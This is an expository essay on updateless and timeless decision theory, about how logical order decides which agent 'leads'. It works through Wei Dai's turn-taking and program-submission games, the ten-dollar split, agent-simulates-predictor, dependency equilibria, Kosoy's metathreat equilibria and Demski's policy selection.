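In the turn-taking game, two agents reason similarly but aren't exact copies. One moves, and the other sees the move and replies. An updateful second player defects, because once it has seen the move, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the first player did. An updateless second player can choose its policy as if it had seen nothing. It has four deterministic policies, and a first player who can predict which one it will follow responds like this:

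| Second player's policy | First player's best move | First gets | Second gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 6 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Match the first move | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 6 | 0 |

Matching is the best of the four policies. The second player leads, like the traveller who pays after his rescue, because the first player chooses its move in response to the second player's policy. A second player that can randomise could exploit this position. If it always answers defection with defection but answers cooperation with cooperation only 21 per cent of the time, the first player still does slightly better by cooperating, averaging 1.05 points instead of 1, and the second player averages 5.79.

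Dai then gives the second player enough computing power to simulate the first and determine its move with certainty. Dai argues that this certainty removes the correlation, because if the first player certainly cooperates, it does so whether the second player cooperates or defects. The second player therefore defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so both get 1.

Choosing a whole policy at once doesn't prevent this. If the second player already knows the first player's output when it compares the four policies, it treats that output as a constant. Always defecting gets 6 and matching gets 5 if the first player cooperates, and both get 1 if it defects, so always defecting looks at least as good as matching in either case. The agent loses the benefit of ignoring its observations because its calculations supply the same information.

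Dai traced the problem to the "mathematical intuition subroutine", the part of his theory he had left as a placeholder. If the subroutine maximises accuracy, it will simulate the opponent whenever it can, and both players will defect. A less accurate subroutine might do better, but the theory optimises only the agent's output, not how the subroutine works. An obvious remedy is logical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy without treating even the results of one's own calculations as fixed facts. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a list of the field's open problems, Dai wrote that it still wasn't clear how to make this work.

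One participant in the 2009 discussion wondered how the weaker first player could predict a stronger second player that it can't simulate. The first player only needs to know that the second will treat the first move as settled, because defecting then gives the second player a higher payoff whatever that move is.

Vladimir Nesov questioned whether the second player would get a fixed answer. The first player's move might depend on the second's, for example if the first player cooperates only when it concludes that the second will too. The second player's analysis would then return a function of its own move instead of a plain "cooperate" or "defect". Dai replied that a player with more computing power can keep simulating until the other runs out of time and has to output something. Nesov considered exact simulation a brute-force method and a bad idea, since one can often prove general facts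 about how a program behaves without running it. He also asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection. Dai answered that in his formulation the second player has no choice, because the subroutine decides whether to simulate.

Dai is right that a program with a time limit has a definite output, but that output can still depend on the second player's policy. The first player may have used its limited time to work out whether the second would match it, and cooperated for that reason. The simulation would then return "cooperate", and the second player would be mistaken to infer that the first would have cooperated with a defector. Conditional probability does not capture this dependence once the output is certain, whereas a theory that intervenes on the second player's policy could in principle capture it. Nobody in the discussion could say how to calculate the result of such an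 intervention.

Dai also suggested a general rule for who leads. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B's choice is logically earlier, because B can treat A's choice as depending on B's own, while A has to take B's as given. By this rule, the first player, which is weaker, leads in the turn-taking game. It gains nothing from leading, because a follower that best-responds will defect whatever the leader does. Both players would be better off if the second player led.

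### A program for two others to read

In Dai's other game, a host has built two TDT agents that can't modify themselves. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. You design a third program, and the two agents read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player knows which opponent it faces.

Suppose you submit a CDT agent, which always defects. Each TDT agent the host picked faces the other TDT agent half the time and your program the other half. The two TDT agents reason alike, so they cooperate or defect together. Each averages 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 if they cooperate and gets 1 against either opponent if they defect, so they cooperate and your program gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent instead, all three cooperate and everyone gets 5.

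Dai concluded that you should submit the defector whichever theory you hold. The two agents read your program, so it influences them through ordinary causation, which CDT and TDT treat the same way. If you had to play in person, you would want to turn yourself into a CDT agent beforehand. This appeared to refute the claim that TDT is reflectively consistent.

In his first reply under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky suggested that the game might fall outside the class of problems he had claimed to cover, because the two agents respond to how your decision depends on theirs and not directly to your decision. He also asked what would happen if the two agents defected unconditionally whenever the third program was a CDT agent.

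| Program submitted | What the two agents do | Your program gets | Each of the two gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperate | 6 | 2.5 |
| Defector | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| TDT agent | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |

If the two agents choose their best response to whatever code they read, you lead by submitting a defector. But if their policy is to defect against any group that contains a defector, and you know this when you write the program, you do best to submit a TDT agent and get 5 points. They then lead, even though they read your code after you wrote it. Each of them loses 1.5 points by punishing a defector, so an agent that decided afresh after reading the code wouldn't do it. But when the policy works, they never have to punish anyone.

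So choosing to be a defector makes you the leader only if the other agents' policy adjusts to your choice. Dai agreed that there were at least two equilibria when the submitter runs TDT, and he changed the rules to try to leave only his own. In one revision, the host builds the two agents after you have written your program and puts its code directly into their beliefs, without telling them that anyone wrote it. Yudkowsky answered that they might infer anyway that it had an author.

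In another revision, you play in person. The two agents get a copy of your code and commit to their moves before you make yours. A CDT player reasons that nothing it does can now affect their moves, so it defects. The agents know this and cooperate, since cooperating still gets them 2.5 on average. A TDT player that wants the same treatment could turn itself into a CDT player beforehand. The agents could try to deter this by defecting against any player that switches, and the player could try to defeat the deterrent by resolving to switch anyway. Dai asked who would win if nobody's choice was logically earlier, but had no answer.

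### Who wrote the cardboard

Yudkowsky thought Dai was reducing the game to one in which you might be playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Agents can reasonably keep cooperating with each other if the probability d of meeting the cardboard is low enough. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth 5(1 − d) and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate as long as d is below four fifths. The cardboard sometimes gets 6, but he didn't think this made it more rational than the agents it beats.

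Yudkowsky recognised that winning can't be dismissed so easily. In Newcomb's problem, a piece of cardboard that reads "take only one box" does better than a CDT agent, and he was happy to call it smarter. But he asked who had written that message and why they hadn't written a different one. If nobody wrote it, the cardboard does lead, because the other players' policy had no reasoning to influence, but it can't adapt to a more complicated situation. If you wrote "D" because you expected the TDT agents to cooperate anyway, your choice depended on their policy. Calling the result a piece of cardboard then assumes that you lead, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

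This is a good reply to the original game, where a person chooses the program after considering the response, but it is weaker against a defector that nobody planned. Another commenter imagined two populations of TDT agents, each with one new child. Alice is an ordinary TDT agent, while Bob has a random mutation that makes him a CDT agent. They look the same to their neighbours and spend their lives playing Prisoner's Dilemmas with them. Alice gets 5 in each game and Bob gets 6. A threat to punish mutants can't deter the mutation, because it is random. It is also unclear what would keep the number of Bobs small, since the TDT agents do best by cooperating until four in five of their opponents are defectors.

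Bob leads by Yudkowsky's test because he is cardboard without an author. Dai concluded from cases like this that even if TDT agents have good reason to remain as they are, someone who isn't yet a TDT agent may have good reason not to become one. Yudkowsky said the key issue was his theory's incomplete account of logical order. Dai agreed that this was a big part of the puzzle, but doubted that solving it would fully explain why the less sophisticated player wins.

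### A limited number of places

Yudkowsky also objected that a TDT agent would never need to rewrite itself as a CDT agent, since any reason to do so would equally be a reason just to defect. Dai replied that the rewrite would disguise the agent. If the host mostly picks players that were CDT agents from the start, and the two agents see only the finished code, they can't tell a converted agent from an original one. Carrying out a threat to punish converted agents would then mean punishing the original ones too. Dai thought this would make the threat less credible, although he didn't know how to define credibility for such agents.

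Nesov replied that others can still infer that many agents who look like CDT agents are probably in disguise. The disguise becomes less useful as more agents adopt it. Those who want the advantage must settle among themselves who gets to look like what, because, in his words, "first-mover configurations is a limited resource".

The payoffs of the submitted-program game roughly show the limit. Suppose a fraction g of submitters send a defector no matter what, as blind mutation would, and the rest send one only if it benefits them. If the two agents always cooperate, everyone sends a defector and the agents average 2.5. If the agents punish defectors, the fraction g still send them and the rest send TDT agents. The agents then get 1 when a defector is sent and 5 when a TDT agent is sent, for an average of 5 − 4g. This is more than 2.5 when g is below five eighths, so imitators avoid punishment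 only if at least five eighths of submitters would have sent a defector anyway. This calculation assumes that the two agents lead the imitators. An imitator who would send a defector whatever the agents' policy would count as part of g.

In his first reply to Dai, Yudkowsky had described a related scarcity. He suspected that independence from other agents might be a resource that one can use up but not replace. Suppose a group makes up a share s of a large population, its members all decide alike, and everyone else cooperates regardless. Each member gets 5 per game if the group cooperates and 6(1 − s) + s = 6 − 5s on average if it defects, so the group gains by defecting if it makes up less than a fifth of the population. But an agent can't get into a small group by deciding to act on random noise, because others who reason the same way will try it too. And if every small group defects because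 of this argument, they are all following the same reasoning, so they no longer count as small groups.

### One defector among ninety-nine

Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the problem on a larger scale in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. Ninety-nine agents follow a logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT and UDT, and one follows CDT. No agent can read another's code. Suppose each agent plays every other agent once, with the payoffs above. Each LDT agent cooperates and gets 98 × 5 + 0 = 490 points, while the CDT agent gets 99 × 6 = 594.

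Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to credit this advantage to CDT. An LDT agent in the CDT agent's place would also defect and do equally well if its algorithm were just different enough that it didn't see its choice as correlated with the others'. That LDT agent would also do better than the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. The advantage therefore comes from being uncorrelated with the others, and using CDT is only one way to achieve that.

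He also argues that the contest is unfair. Suppose there is a $20 bill in the street, and two days ago a predictor bombed an orphanage if LDT's output today would be to pick it up. The LDT agent leaves the money, while the CDT agent takes it, reasoning that the predictor has already gone. The CDT agent considers the test fair because anyone who picks up the bill gets $20, but the LDT agent sees a penalty that depends on which algorithm performs the act. Similarly, in the tournament an LDT agent faces 98 players who mirror its choice, and the CDT agent faces none.

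Still, Yudkowsky concedes that the example technically refutes the claim that LDT does well on every problem CDT considers fair, and on others too. He also concedes that the tournament seems fairly natural, unlike the orphanage. Jaime Sevilla Molina, in a comment on the page, questions whether the LDT agents have lost anything. They would each get 99 points by defecting, instead of 490. They do badly only if the aim is to finish ahead of the CDT agent, which no fixed choice of theirs would achieve.

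That answers what the LDT agents should do once they are in the tournament, but not which kind of agent to be. Dai's 2023 list still includes the three-player version. In the discussion below it, cousin_it suggests that group size explains the result. If two groups can each coordinate internally and each cares only about its own average score, the smaller one defects and does better, whatever theory its members follow. Dai objects that a single TDT agent among CDT agents gains no such advantage. He is right, since everyone defects in that case, but this shows only that a small group needs a cooperative majority to exploit. His more serious objection is that TDT agents don't care about each other and would exploit each other if they could do so without consequences, so explaining their cooperation as group loyalty would be misleading.

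### Equilibria without a leader

Perhaps one could settle these games without deciding who leads. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tried something similar for the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), where he wanted to show that cooperation in a one-shot game can be rational. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* keeps the players' actions causally independent but allows their decisions to depend on each other.

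A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which every action a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for that player, conditional on taking it. If an action has probability zero, one takes a limit of distributions that give it positive probability. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.3, both defect with probability 0.3, and each of the two outcomes where only one cooperates has probability 0.2. A player who cooperates then expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.6, for an expected payoff of 3. A player who defects expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Both actions have the same expected payoff, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

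Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are also dependency equilibria, and there are far too many such equilibria. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the concept to games with private information and proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players without making others worse off is a dependency equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) explains that a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, whereas its dependency equilibria form a space of many dimensions. The concept describes correlated players without making either of them the leader, but it doesn't explain where the correlation comes from or which equilibrium they should expect. It also doesn't resolve Dai's turn-taking game, because a second player who has computed the first move no longer has the beliefs that made cooperation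 worthwhile.

### Kosoy's equilibrium for transparent agents

Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, tried to narrow the possibilities. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should choose on the assumption that they will all choose alike. Kosoy wanted a version for games in which the players' positions differ. She begins with CDT agents that can rewrite themselves before the game. Each agent chooses a program that takes the other's finished program as input and outputs a move.

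One such program, a "cliquebot", cooperates if the other program begins with the same code and defects otherwise. Two cliquebots are in equilibrium because each gets 5, and a player who switches to something else gets at most 1. Unfortunately, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are two cliquebots that cooperate with each other only with some probability p. If they randomize independently, each averages 1 + 4p with the payoffs used here. At p = ½, each averages 3, and neither player can do better by switching programs because the other's program would then defect.

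Kosoy uses two methods to remove the bad equilibria. One is to let players make mistakes, with larger losses of payoff being less likely. At temperature T, a player chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the strategy's expected payoff. At T = 0.1, a strategy whose expected payoff is one point lower is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. As T falls to zero, the strategies approach what Kosoy calls a thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature. She believes this rules out the pair of unconditional defectors, but it does not rule out half-hearted cliquebots. The defectors are replaced because other programs do just as well against a defector and better against the occasional different program.

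Her other device restricts the programs players can choose. She interprets a half-hearted cliquebot as making an infinite series of threats. It threatens to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p, then against anyone who doesn't make that threat, and so on. If there were a highest threat, nobody would have a reason to make it, and the threats below it would fail in turn. So at level 1 of what she calls the metathreat hierarchy, players can choose only a rule for responding to each move the other might make, using m coin flips. At level 2, they choose rules for responding to level 1 rules, and so on. Each rule must also have some particular response that it has at least a small chance of giving, whatever the other player does.

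This last condition deals with the loops described earlier. If two players match each other's moves, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. Suppose instead that each player always cooperates if the other cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2^−m if the other defects. If each cooperates with probability c overall, then c must equal c + (1 − c)2^−m, which is true only when c is 1, so both players cooperate and get 5. A player who always defects against this rule with ten coin flips (m = 10) meets a cooperator in one of every 1,024 games on average, for an average payoff of about 1.005.

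A metathreat equilibrium at a given level is the pattern of ordinary moves that results when players choose their rules in a zero-temperature thermodynamic equilibrium and the number of coin flips grows without limit. Kosoy shows that every game has at least one metathreat equilibrium at every level. She believes, but doesn't prove, that mutual cooperation is the only one at level 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither player leads, since both choose rules at the same time and each rule responds to the other player's moves.

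Her sketch of an agent that would play this way is also relevant to the turn-taking game. The agent chooses its rule while still uncertain about the other player. It then uses enough computing power to predict the other's choice with certainty, and applies the rule to that prediction. Knowing the other player's move does no harm if the agent has already decided how to respond to it. The agent must still delay its best calculations until it has chosen its rule, and Kosoy calls the design not entirely natural because it treats "opponent actions" as a special category.

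In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano asked whether thermodynamic equilibria differ in any meaningful way from proper equilibria, an existing concept in which worse mistakes are much less likely. Kosoy thought it plausible that they don't at zero temperature, though thermodynamic equilibria apply more naturally to games with continuous strategies. Stuart Armstrong asked whether mutual cooperation would survive if the payoffs changed but each player still ranked the outcomes in the same order. It might not, because the rules above are no longer in equilibrium if both players would get more on average by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With Dai's payoffs, taking turns averages 3, so the problem doesn't arise. Kosoy left open whether equilibria at higher levels are Pareto-optimal, and whether they converge as the level rises.

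Even if all of this worked out, it wouldn't settle the submitted-program game. Kosoy's players can respond to the particular opponent they face, whereas Dai's two agents have to use the same move against each other and against the defector. Kosoy returned to Dai's game in the discussion of his 2023 list, where she described an unpublished idea about learning agents that begin by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands. When a group of agents can guarantee the payoffs its members demand, they settle on those payoffs, and the others continue the process.

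In the three-player game, identical agents of this kind would all cooperate. If one lowered its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two might cooperate while it defected. If all three moved at very different speeds, they might all defect. The most stubborn agent can therefore end up as the defector, but stubbornness is risky when others are stubborn too. An agent's prior affects how quickly it gives way, and Dai asked how an agent should choose one. He said it would be pretty unsatisfying if the choice were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy replied that it is subjective, and that no prior is best in every world.

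## Dividing ten dollars with a stronger predictor

In Dai's turn-taking game, both players do badly because one of them can compute the other's move. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described a game in which only the better predictor does badly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents a version in which a human and a UDT agent each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, but not the other way around.

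Without prediction, the game has 12 equilibria in which nobody randomises. Eleven of them are the pairs that add up to 10, from 0 and 10 through 5 and 5 to 10 and 0. A player who raised their number would push the total over 10 and get nothing, and a player who lowered it would get less. In the remaining equilibrium, both players write 10 and get nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own number, because writing 0 earns nothing and any higher number still pushes the total over 10. As with the price of the rescue in the desert, the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

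In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the human doesn't know how UDT works, but he has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that writing 9 is safe because the agent will foresee it and write 1. He writes 9, and the agent writes 1 as he expected.

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
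| 10 | Any number | 10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Nine is the largest number he can safely write. If he writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so he would be relying on it to break the tie in his favor. Randomising wouldn't help him either, because the agent would rather write any number that might earn it money than write 0, and if it writes at least 1, he can get at most 9.

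Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent almost gives him an "epistemic high ground". They find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

### Why the better predictor follows

The human leads in the sense defined earlier. The agent's number is a function of the human's, which doesn't vary with the agent's policy because he thought only about what a strong predictor would do.

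As in the turn-taking game, the agent follows because it treats the number it has computed as a fact that its own policy can't affect. Predictive power alone wouldn't make it a follower.

Proof-based UDT, a formal version of the theory that Soares and Fallenstein describe, illustrates this. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it searches for a proof that adopting one of its policies leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In the ten-dollar game, a simulation of the human amounts to a proof that he writes 9. The agent therefore finds no proof that any number would earn it more than $1, but it does find a proof that writing 1 earns $1, so it writes 1.

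The same procedure makes the agent a leader when the other player's choice depends on the agent's policy. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a blackmailer who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent first considers the best outcome, losing nothing. It finds a proof that refusing to pay leads to this outcome, because the blackmailer runs the same algorithm to predict the agent and would predict the refusal. So the agent refuses, and the blackmailer never releases the virus. The agent leads even though the blackmailer predicts it perfectly, because working out what he does requires working out what the agent would do.

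*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, reduces the ten-dollar game to numbers from 0 to 3 and considers only the choice between 1 and 2. If both players write 2, they get nothing. Otherwise, each gets the number they wrote. In the comments, one reader objected that the human makes no binding commitment. Another replied that working out his best strategy against a perfect predictor has the same effect, since it narrows the options the agent thinks he might take. A third pointed out that the outcome would be the same if the human showed the agent his number and left the room.

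Someone also argued that the human must be a perfect predictor too, because he correctly foresees that the agent will give way. But the human reaches this prediction from a general fact about the agent, without running it. Slepnev replied that one can make the distinction between these two ways of predicting mathematically precise.

The agent's predictions don't have to be perfect. In the small game, writing 1 always earns $1, while writing 2 earns $2 if the agent foresees it and nothing if it doesn't. Writing 2 is therefore better if the agent is right more than half the time. In the ten-dollar game, suppose that when the human writes 9, the agent writes 1 with probability a and otherwise writes something larger. The human then expects 9a dollars, which is more than a guaranteed $5 if a is above 5/9.

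### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure, now known as "agent simulates predictor". The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. As usual, one box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box.

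The agent simulates the predictor and so learns whether the opaque box is full. It takes both boxes in either case, because doing so gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty.

The predictor can anticipate this without a simulation. Dai later explained that it might reason that the agent isn't updateless about logical facts and has enough computing power to work out the prediction. Once the agent has done so, it will prefer both boxes whatever the prediction was. So the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

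Dai thinks the human in the ten-dollar game can reason in the same way. Whatever the human writes, the agent will compute it and then play the best response, so the human should demand $9. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the human gains from the agent's weakness.

One response to both problems was that they stipulate a weak player who behaves like a rock. Yudkowsky similarly compared Dai's defector to a piece of cardboard. Dai replied that the predictor isn't a rock, because it predicts by reasoning about the agent's design.

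Another commenter asked why UDT doesn't recommend taking one box anyway, as it does when both boxes are transparent. The agent seems to learn no more from simulating the predictor than it would from looking inside the box. But in the existing formal versions, the agent sets aside only what it observes and takes what it has calculated as given.

The agent could also decline to simulate the predictor. If it did so predictably, it would get $1,000,000. Slepnev answered that the aim is a general theory that handles this case without special instructions, and that the formal versions of UDT did not include the concept of deciding to stop thinking.

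### Three candidates for logical order

Under Dai's rule, the player with too little computing power to simulate the other is logically earlier. This makes the human the leader in the ten-dollar game, but the rule doesn't cover players with equal computing power. The earlier position also isn't always better. In rock-paper-scissors, the stronger player can predict the weaker player's move and can choose its own by a calculation on the digits of π that the weaker player can't finish.

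The researcher Abram Demski has described logical time in terms of proof length. In his picture, a machine proves every theorem in turn, starting with those that have the shortest proofs, and a fact's position in logical time is the point at which the machine proves it. In the ten-dollar game, the obvious proof of what the agent writes contains the whole calculation of what the human writes, plus the agent's reply, so the human's choice comes earlier.

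Demski also gives the more familiar example of a chess player who considers moving her bishop, plays the game forward in her head, loses, and decides against the move. The imagined game is logically earlier than the move she makes, because the move depends on it. Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. In his view, a picture of logical time only shows how logical facts depend on each other, and the notion of time adds nothing formally.

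*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) explains that the order in which an agent finds proofs can also affect its decision. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and knows the order in which it will search for proofs. If it could prove that it takes the $5, it could also prove that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If it found this proof before the correct one, it would take the $5. So if "the agent takes the $5" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system like Peano arithmetic that can prove this conditional can also prove that the agent takes the $5. The agent therefore proves that it takes the $5, and takes it.

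To fix this, Vladimir Nesov has the agent first check whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and take that action immediately if it can. As long as the axioms prove only truths, the agent will never find such a proof and can then compare its options correctly. Benson-Tilsen shows that in his model, only a search order with this effect guarantees the best choice. He finds the strategy unappealing because the agent deliberately cripples its self-knowledge. The agent in the ten-dollar game has a similar problem with its knowledge of the human.

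The remaining candidate is the strength of each player's logic. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases in which one player can search every proof in Peano arithmetic. In both cases, the other player can search only proofs up to a certain length, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

| | Agent has the stronger logic | Predictor has the stronger logic |
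|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to a set length | Peano arithmetic, without limit |
| Predictor searches | Peano arithmetic, without limit | ZFC, up to a set length |
| Earlier by computing power | Agent | Predictor |
| Earlier by proof length | Agent | Predictor |
| Earlier if the weaker logic goes first | Predictor | Agent |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

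When the agent has the stronger logic, ZFC, it can prove that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the agent's limited calculation step by step, and ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The predictor searches for this proof, so the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box.

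When the predictor has the stronger logic, the agent can retrace the predictor's limited calculation. If the predictor fills the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes gets $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty, the agent proves that taking both gets $1,000 and can't prove that anything gets more. So the agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor finds a short proof in ZFC that the agent will take both, and leaves the box empty.

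Computing power and proof length both give the order that the agent acts on. Putting the weaker logic first reverses that order. This is clearly wrong when the agent takes one box, because the predictor is responding to the agent. In the other case the reversed order is partly right, because the predictor's short proof is about the agent. If the agent had been a program that simply takes one box, the predictor would have proved this and filled the box. The agent influences the prediction but can't recognise this with its weaker logic. It treats the predictor's calculation as already settled because the calculation is short.

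Demski describes this as logical time with two dimensions. The agent is later in one dimension because it can search longer proofs, and the predictor is later in the other because it has a stronger logic. Each can work out what the other will do, so their choices depend on each other. One commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggested that taking both boxes might be right, since the agent can't prove in its own logic that the predictor's logic is consistent. He still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box gets nothing, instead of proving that it gets $1,000,000.

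### What logical induction changes

Most predictors make good guesses without proof. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can keep making money without risking large losses. A trader could profit from any regular error in the prices, so such errors disappear over time.

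According to Demski, this reduces the two dimensions of logical time to one. A logical inductor that runs long enough learns to predict what stronger logics would prove, so extra computing time can substitute for a stronger logic.

Agents can still predict each other. An inductor that has run only briefly can predict a much more powerful agent by learning from similar agents in similar situations, if the powerful agent has settled into a reliable pattern. But the prediction might be wrong, so the agent's actual choice always adds a little information, and Demski thinks this breaks the loop.

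Learning from similar cases also gives players something like a history in a game they play only once. Demski suggests treating smaller versions of the game, or versions in which both players have had less time to think, as earlier rounds. Agents could then cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by playing tit for tat, copying what the other player did in the previous round. But repeated games have a huge number of equilibria, and it is hard to separate learning how the other player behaves from teaching them how to behave. In the ten-dollar game, a human who always writes 9 in the smaller versions teaches the agent to write 1, while an agent that always refuses a 9 teaches the human to ask for less. Whichever player does the teaching is the leader, and logical induction doesn't determine which one that is.

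### Choosing a policy before computing

Logical updatelessness would address the agent's mistake directly. But the agent needs reasonable beliefs about long calculations to choose its policy well, and it can get them only by thinking for a while, which also means learning logical facts. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that is updateless about which logical theory it is in, but this does not make it updateless about the results of computations.

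A more modest repair is to choose a policy after a little computation and do the rest afterwards. Demski develops this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent first runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where n is the number it will eventually run and f(n) is much smaller, such as the logarithm of n. It uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's final state and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for all n steps and applies the policy, so its early beliefs determine how it uses everything it learns later. It also occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to.

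UDT 2 is a closely related proposal. Paul Christiano asked in the comments whether policy selection gets anything right that UDT 2 gets wrong, and Demski didn't think so.

Policy selection works in agent simulates predictor only if the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out the prediction, and early enough that the weaker predictor can reproduce the choice. The predictor then responds to the policy, so the agent does best to take one box predictably. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident, the agent can take one box with probability just above 95 per cent and make nearly $50 extra on average. Policy selection also leads the agent to pay in a counterfactual mugging that uses a hard-to-compute mathematical fact instead of a coin, as long as the agent can't compute the fact before it chooses.

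The ten-dollar game is harder, because the human might not respond to the agent's policy. If the agent chooses a policy before simulating him, it can set the highest number it will accept. If he writes that number or less, it writes whatever brings the total to 10. If he writes more, it writes 10 and both get nothing.

| Highest number the agent accepts | Human's best number | Agent gets if he adapts | Agent gets if he writes 9 anyway |
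|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

If the human knows the policy and adapts to it, the agent does best to accept only demands of $1 or less. It then leads and gets $9, even though it is still the stronger predictor. But the human in the original story doesn't adapt. He has heard only that the agent predicts well, and he assumes that an agent that foresees a demand for $9 will give way.

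Let c be the probability, according to the agent's early beliefs, that he will adapt. Accepting up to 9 is worth $1, accepting up to 5 is worth 5c, and accepting only up to 1 is worth 9c. The strictest policy is therefore the best of the three if c is above one ninth.

### When early beliefs are poor

An agent that has barely started thinking may have little idea what c should be. Suppose it sets c to one half and adopts the strictest policy. When it later simulates the human, it finds that he has written 9. Its policy requires it to write 10, so both get nothing, whereas an agent that followed the earlier version of UDT would have got $1. Two updateless agents who choose early can also leave each other with nothing.

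An agent that chooses its policy later has better beliefs, but it is also more likely to have learned facts it would have done better to ignore. Demski considers this a real trade-off and concedes that policy selection gives no guidance on how to choose f. He calls the method a "dirty trick". His results describe only what the agent converges to as n grows, and the more slowly f grows, the longer convergence takes.

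In one of his examples, a creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent using policy selection plants them only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. If its starting information includes axioms about itself, it may already know this when it chooses.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, so that an even earlier state of the inductor determines how to use the early one. This might improve the choice of policy, but someone still has to decide when the earliest stage should end.

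In a problem called Troll Bridge, waiting longer doesn't help. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses during one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. An agent that is initially pessimistic about crossing will cross only in random trials, and the results will confirm its pessimism.

Demski sketched a proof that an optimistic agent also eventually refuses to cross. Roughly, if the agent could prove that crossing gets nothing, it would cross only in random trials, so crossing would in fact get nothing. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent can prove that crossing gets nothing. As long as f keeps growing, the agent will eventually find this proof before it chooses its policy. Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth wants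 to cross. Demski expected the proof to wipe out such a trader but agreed that the argument needed a more careful check.

### Computing power as a red herring

With policy selection, the agent that stops thinking and chooses its policy first may have the advantage. Demski expected play between two such agents to change dramatically if they used different functions f.

Yudkowsky had already objected to this way of thinking about order in his 2009 discussion with Dai. He called using less computing power a red herring and said that moving logically first had nothing to do with using less of it. The contest is over which choices respond to which. An agent can always use less computing power than it has, so a rational agent should never regret having more. TDT needs very little computation on simple problems where the logical structure is given, but an agent too weak to reason about another agent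 that is reasoning about it couldn't use TDT at all.

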